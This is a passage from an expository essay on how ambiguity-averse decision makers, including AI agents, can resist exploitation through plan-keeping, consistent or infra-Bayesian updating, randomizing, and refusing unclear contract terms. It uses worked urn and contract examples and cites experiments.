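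## What protects a cautious agent?

An agent that stops whenever it is uncertain is easy to stall, so extra caution is a poor defence. The agent may do better by keeping to a plan, randomizing, or turning down unclear offers before they can influence it. Each defence works against only some exploits and has drawbacks.

### Keeping to a plan

The earlier arrangement with the three-colour urn pays $100 if the ball is yellow and otherwise lets the agent bet on red or black. A maxmin agent plans to bet on black but switches to red after learning that the ball is not yellow, which cuts the arrangement's worst-case value from $67 to $33.

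The most direct remedy is resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in a 1990 book. A resolute agent bets on black because that was its plan, even though its updated beliefs favour red. A program could do this by fixing its response to every possible message in advance. But it is hard to explain why a rational agent should carry out a plan that it now ranks below another option.

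Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, remove this conflict by changing the agent's beliefs. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its priors, which it selects so that the best plan still looks best after the news. In the urn, the agent updates only the priors that give black a probability of 1/3 or more, the ones under which black is at least as good a bet as red. Black's updated probability then ranges from 1/2 to 2/3. In the worst case black is worth $50 and red $33, so the agent bets on black as planned.

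The drawback is that the agent must take into account things that did not happen. Suppose yellow pays nothing. The best plan is now to bet on red, so the agent keeps only the priors under which red is at least as likely as black, and black's updated probability ranges from 0 to 1/2. The urn, the news and the remaining bets are the same as before. The agent's beliefs differ only because of a prize it can no longer win. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this behaviour to the sunk cost fallacy.

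An agent that treated red and black as equally likely after the news could follow both plans, but not if it could also take $55 for certain after hearing "not yellow". The best plans don't change with this third option, but the agent must now give black a probability of at least 0.55 to prefer black to the $55, and red at least 0.55 to prefer red. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that the agent's beliefs must depend on the options it had as well as the plan it chose. This makes the rule harder to use, but Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, provide algorithms that are easy to implement. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the approach to other kinds of ambiguity aversion, including the smooth model.

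The rule also protects only the choices that the agent planned for. The trader, for example, charges $5 to exchange "red or yellow" for "black or yellow", and another $5 to swap back after the news. If the agent foresees both offers, it plans to make only the first trade, and the rule keeps it to that plan. If the second offer is a surprise, the plan didn't account for it, so no priors need to be discarded to keep the plan optimal. The version of the rule that discards as few priors as possible then discards none, and the agent pays the second $5.

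### Admitting more priors

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) keep Bayes' rule for every prior and change the set of priors instead. They require the set to be rectangular, which means it contains every combination of possible odds for the news and possible beliefs after the news. Pahlke later used a rectangular set for the voter.

In the urn, the probability of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and red's probability after that news also ranges from 1/3 to 1. In the original set, each of these probabilities determines the other. If "not yellow" is certain, for example, there are 60 black balls, and red has probability 1/3. The rectangular set also contains the combination in which "not yellow" and red are both certain, although the agent knows that only 30 of the 90 balls are red. Under the rectangular set, the plan to bet on black is worth $0 in the worst case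 and the plan to bet on red $33, so the agent plans to bet on red and does so.

| Method | Black's probability after "not yellow" | Plan | Later bet | Worst case of the later bet, by the original priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian updating | 0 to 2/3 | Black | Red | $33 |
| Hanany and Klibanoff's updating | 1/2 to 2/3 | Black | Black | $67 |
| Rectangular set | 0 to 2/3 | Red | Red | $33 |

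Epstein and Schneider find the same reversal in a similar urn and accept that dynamic consistency is problematic there. Rectangular sets are more natural when uncertainty arrives one step at a time. Suppose a price rises or falls by $1 each day, and the agent knows only that the chance of a rise is between 0.4 and 0.6 every day. The agent can then combine any chance in that range for today with any chance in that range for tomorrow without contradicting what it knows. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) derive a similar condition for the smooth model and find that it holds in fewer cases than one might expect.

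A rectangular set of beliefs stops the agent from regretting its choices but does little to protect it from exploitation, because it still makes the same choices. The voter with Pahlke's beliefs still keeps the status quo every time, so the politician gets what she wants. Bose and Renou note that their flexible players would tell the truth without any ambiguous messages if their beliefs were rectangular, so the designer succeeds there too.

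### Infra-Bayesian updating

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of maxmin choice that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for AI agents. It addresses the problem that no agent can hold a complete description of a world that contains itself and other equally complex systems. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* lists an update rule that gives dynamic consistency as the first requirement for the theory.

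Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain the rule. The agent attaches to each prior μ an offset *b*, which starts at zero. When news arrives, the agent updates each pair as follows:

$$(\mu,\,b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\mu L,\;\; b+\mu((1-L)\,g)\big)$$

Here *L* is 1 for outcomes still possible and 0 for the others, and *g* is what the agent receives in each outcome. The agent keeps the original probabilities of the remaining outcomes. It adds to the offset the average amount it would have received from the outcomes the news ruled out. A final rescaling leaves the ranking of its options unchanged.

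After "not yellow", the offset is the value of the yellow prize under each prior:

| Black balls | Offset | Value of betting on black | Value of betting on red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $67 | $67 | $100 |
| 30 | $33 | $67 | $67 |
| 60 | $0 | $67 | $33 |

In the worst case, black is worth $67 and red $33, the same as when the agent made its plan, so it bets on black. If yellow had paid nothing, all the offsets would be zero, and the agent would bet on red. This is the same drawback as with Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, because a prize the agent can no longer win still affects its choice. But the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need to consult its list of options or discard any priors. It also turns down the trader's surprise offer, because in the worst case keeping black is worth about $62 and swapping back about $23.

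The same rule would protect the voter. After message A, the offset includes what he would have received from the new policy after message B, so being right after one message again balances being wrong after the other.

Aryal and colleagues built the first reinforcement learning agent that works this way. It had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in an environment with unknown odds. It also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box based on what it expects the agent to do. These are simple decision problems with no changing state, so the agent's resistance to ambiguous evidence is still only inferred from its update rule.

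### What planning ahead leaves open

Planning ahead does not help the salesperson, who receives no news. A sender less averse to ambiguity than the one in Cheng's no-gain theorem can still profit when the listener has more than two actions.

That profit need not come from the listener. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a regulator designs a stress test for banks, which are equally likely to be weak or healthy. An investor chooses among three investments:

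| Investment | Regulator and investor if banks are weak | Regulator and investor if banks are healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Bold | −1 and −1 | 2 and 2 |
| Speculative | −4 and 2 | −4 and −4 |

If the test always revealed the truth, the investor would speculate whenever banks were weak. The best unambiguous test therefore sometimes recommends the cautious investment even when banks are healthy. This test gives each side an average payoff of 1.25.

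Now suppose a third party picks one of two tests. Under the first, the investor is advised to make the bold investment if banks are healthy and the cautious one if they are weak. Under the second, she is always advised to make the cautious one. The regulator thinks the first test has a 90% chance of being used. An ambiguity-neutral investor who agreed would speculate after hearing "cautious", but a sufficiently ambiguity-averse one follows the advice in case the uninformative test was used. In the smooth model with φ(*x*) = −*e*^(−*ax*), this happens if *a* is at least about 1.1. Both sides then get 1.4 by the regulator's estimate. The investor is following the plan she judged best at the start, and any defence that kept her from hearing the test result would leave her worse off.

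### Tossing a coin

In a 1961 comment on Ellsberg's article, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out that anyone betting on a draw from an urn with an unknown mix of two colours can toss a fair coin to choose a colour. The bet then wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so there is no reason to pay extra for an urn with known odds.

The salesperson can do the same with the contract that pays 3/2 for a sale in one unspecified region. Covering both regions earns him 0 after costs. If he tosses a coin and covers only East or only West, he picks the region that counts half the time, so he earns ½ · ½ − ½ · ¼ = 1/8 on average under either payment rule. Dütting and colleagues show that to get both regions covered, the employer must then raise his expected pay to 1, the same as under an ordinary contract.

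They prove that this holds generally. Suppose the agent can choose any mixture of actions, and an ambiguous contract leads him to choose the mixture ψ at an expected cost to the employer of *T*.

1. Consider every payment rule that would cost her *T* if he chose ψ.
2. Imagine a game in which the agent picks a mixture and an opponent picks one of these rules to make the agent's payoff as low as possible.
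3. By the minimax theorem, the opponent has a single rule against which no mixture earns the agent more than ψ does.
4. The employer could announce that rule alone. The agent would still choose ψ, and both sides would get the same payoffs as before.

The proof resembles Cheng's for ambiguous evidence.

Randomizing also helps against hidden price rules. Under Rules A and B, a $40 buyer who reports $20 a third of the time and $30 otherwise gains $6.67 on average whichever rule applies, compared with nothing if he reports honestly. But randomizing can't help when every option except one looks bad in the same case. The agent that stops after a false warning fears that acting will fail, and acting half the time would only halve that risk.

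The ability to randomize can also leave the agent worse off. In the example where an ambiguous contract raised the agent's payoff from 0 to 0.2, he can guarantee himself a payoff of 1 by tossing a coin between the two shortcuts. An employer who expects this won't offer the ambiguous contract. She goes back to paying for a shortcut, and the agent gets 0.

### When the coin lands too early

Raiffa's argument depends on when the agent considers the worst case. Let *U*(E, *t*) and *U*(W, *t*) be what the salesperson earns from covering only East or only West under payment rule *t*. If he considers the worst case before the toss, the coin is worth

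$$\min_t\Big[\tfrac12U(E,t)+\tfrac12U(W,t)\Big]=\tfrac18$$

If he considers it after the coin has landed, he fears the West rule when he has to cover East, and the East rule when he has to cover West:

$$\tfrac12\min_tU(E,t)+\tfrac12\min_tU(W,t)=-\tfrac14$$

This is worse than the 0 he gets from covering both regions, so the employer's contract works again.

If somebody chooses the rule after learning how the coin landed, the second calculation is correct. The agent therefore has to keep the toss secret until the rule is fixed, and an AI agent would need random numbers that the other side cannot predict. Even if the rule is already fixed, the coin helps only an agent that can keep to its plan, because once the coin lands on East, covering East alone looks worse than covering both regions. Dütting and colleagues cite an assumption of Bade's under which agents don't update their beliefs after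 an irrelevant signal such as a coin toss. Such an agent still fears both rules after the toss, so it gets no benefit from it.

Two models allow for agents between these extremes. In Kota Saito's 2015 model, an agent can be unsure whether randomizing removes ambiguity. If the salesperson gives weight δ to the case where it does, the toss is worth δ/8 − (1 − δ)/4, which is positive only if δ is above 2/3. Shaowei Ke and Qi Zhang (2020) describe an agent that thinks some of the uncertainty is settled before it moves and the rest afterwards. A coin protects this agent only against the part that is already settled. In their model, then, an agent has more reason to trust a coin when the payment rule is already in a sealed envelope than when a manager will choose it later.

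### Do people hedge?

In the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues, the order of the two sample draws could serve as a coin flip, so subjects didn't need a coin of their own. A maxmin agent who thought every mix was possible would have used it, but only 3 of the 27 subjects did. Of the 17 who chose white after both mixed pairs, 15 said they would also have chosen white without any sample draws, which suggests that they ignored the hedge.

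Kuzmics and colleagues also describe a 2017 experiment by Yang and Yao in which the payments themselves provided the hedge. Subjects chose between an urn with a known mix of white and red balls and one with an unknown mix. They won a prize if the first ball drawn was white, and the same prize again if the second was red. Both urns pay the same on average, but the unknown urn is less risky, so a risk-averse person should choose it even if they dislike ambiguity. Between 27% and 52% of subjects, depending on the treatment, violated the predictions of the standard models.

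Aurélien Baillon, Yoram Halevy and Chen Li found more hedging in *Randomize at Your Own Risk* (2022). Experimenters often ask several questions and then pay for one chosen at random. Someone who bets on red in one question and black in another has in effect tossed a coin to choose the colour. About half of the ambiguity-averse subjects seemed to treat the questions as a single problem, while the rest considered each one separately. An employer who relies on an ambiguous contract would therefore deter only some people. An AI agent's developer could build in the hedge, but would have to check that the agent doesn't reconsider after the toss.

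### Refusing unclear terms

An agent can also refuse to deal. This limits the politician to 75%, as before, but only if the voter can decline to listen before any message arrives. The salesperson loses nothing by turning down the vague contract, which was worth 0 to him. If the employer has nobody else to hire, she then does best to offer the ordinary contract, which is worth 1/4 to him.

A less drastic policy is to accept only ambiguity-proof terms, in which no two payment rules cross. The agent can check this by comparing the payments for each outcome, without estimating any probabilities. The employer still has some freedom under this policy. For example, Dütting and colleagues show that she can leave the rate α open in contracts that pay α(*x* − β)^*d* for output *x*, if she fixes β and *d* and output cannot fall below β.

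Courts offer a third form of protection. Under the doctrine of *contra proferentem*, a court that cannot otherwise settle what a term means interprets it against the party who drafted it. US courts apply this doctrine most readily to insurance policies, and a 1993 EU directive requires a similar rule for consumer contracts.

Under this doctrine, the salesperson would receive 3/2 for a sale in either region. He would cover both, and the employer would keep only 1/2 on average, compared with 1 under the clear contract, so she would write the clear one. More generally, if the court always awards the highest payment that any reading allows for the outcome that occurred, the set of rules amounts to one ordinary contract, and the employer gains nothing from vagueness. Reading Rules A and B the same way would let every buyer have the good for $20, so the seller would do better to post her fixed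 price of $30.

This protection has two gaps. First, a contract can leave the odds unknown in perfectly clear words, such as "an urn will decide which region counts", and a court might enforce it as written. Second, the agent must be confident that the court will rule in the agent's favor. Dütting and colleagues mention a court's decision as one possible source of the ambiguity, and a maxmin salesperson who thinks the judge might side with the employer still fears that either rule could apply.

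When an agent refuses an ambiguous contract in any of these ways, the employer offers her best ordinary contract instead. The salesperson gains 1/4 from the change, but the agent whose ambiguous contract benefited both sides loses 0.2. Refusing ambiguous messages can also hurt the person who refuses, as it would Bose and Renou's flexible players and the finance manager. An agent would therefore do better to compare each offer with what would replace it than to refuse everything ambiguous.

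An agent who refuses all unclear terms is also easy to stall. Suppose the employer offers the clear contract, and a competitor spreads doubt about whether it covers West sales. A salesperson with this policy gives up 1/4, and the employer loses 1. A salesperson who knows that a court would resolve the doubt in his favour can sign and cover both regions as before. Asking the employer to confirm the terms would also work, unless the competitor can keep raising new doubts.

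### Matching defences to exploits

In the table, "proved" means a theorem covers the result, "example" means the result was calculated for one case, and "inferred" means the result is a conclusion drawn from how the exploit works. "Planning ahead" means resolute choice or consistent updating, since a rectangular set leaves the agent's choices unchanged.

| Exploit | Planning ahead | Randomizing alone | Refusing, or reading terms against the drafter |
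|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous evidence from a maxmin sender | Removes the sender's gain if the listener can also randomize (proved) | No help after a message arrives (example) | Opting out beforehand restores the 75% limit for the voter (example) |
| Ambiguous evidence from a less averse sender | Removes the gain when there are two actions (proved), but not always with three (example) | No help after a message arrives (inferred) | May forgo a mutual gain (example) |
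| Ambiguous payment rules | No help, because no news arrives (inferred) | Removes the employer's gain if the agent goes through with the toss (proved) | Ambiguity-proof terms remove the gain (proved), and so does a predictable court (inferred) |
| Hidden price rules | No help (inferred) | Gives the $40 buyer at least $6.67 (example) | A predictable court removes the gain (inferred) |
| Secretly falling price | Leaves buyers at least what the best one-step auction would (proved) | No help (inferred) | Staying out also forgoes the purchase (inferred) |
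| Trades that lead to a sure loss | Prevents the loss if the agent foresees the offers (example) | Does not stop the trades (inferred) | Refusing every trade prevents the loss (inferred) |
| False warnings that stall the agent | Lets the agent ignore them if that was its plan (example) | No help (inferred) | Makes stalling easier (inferred) |
| Random sales to a loss-averse buyer | A resolute buyer can stick to never buying (inferred) | No help (inferred) | Staying away from the shop prevents the loss (inferred) |
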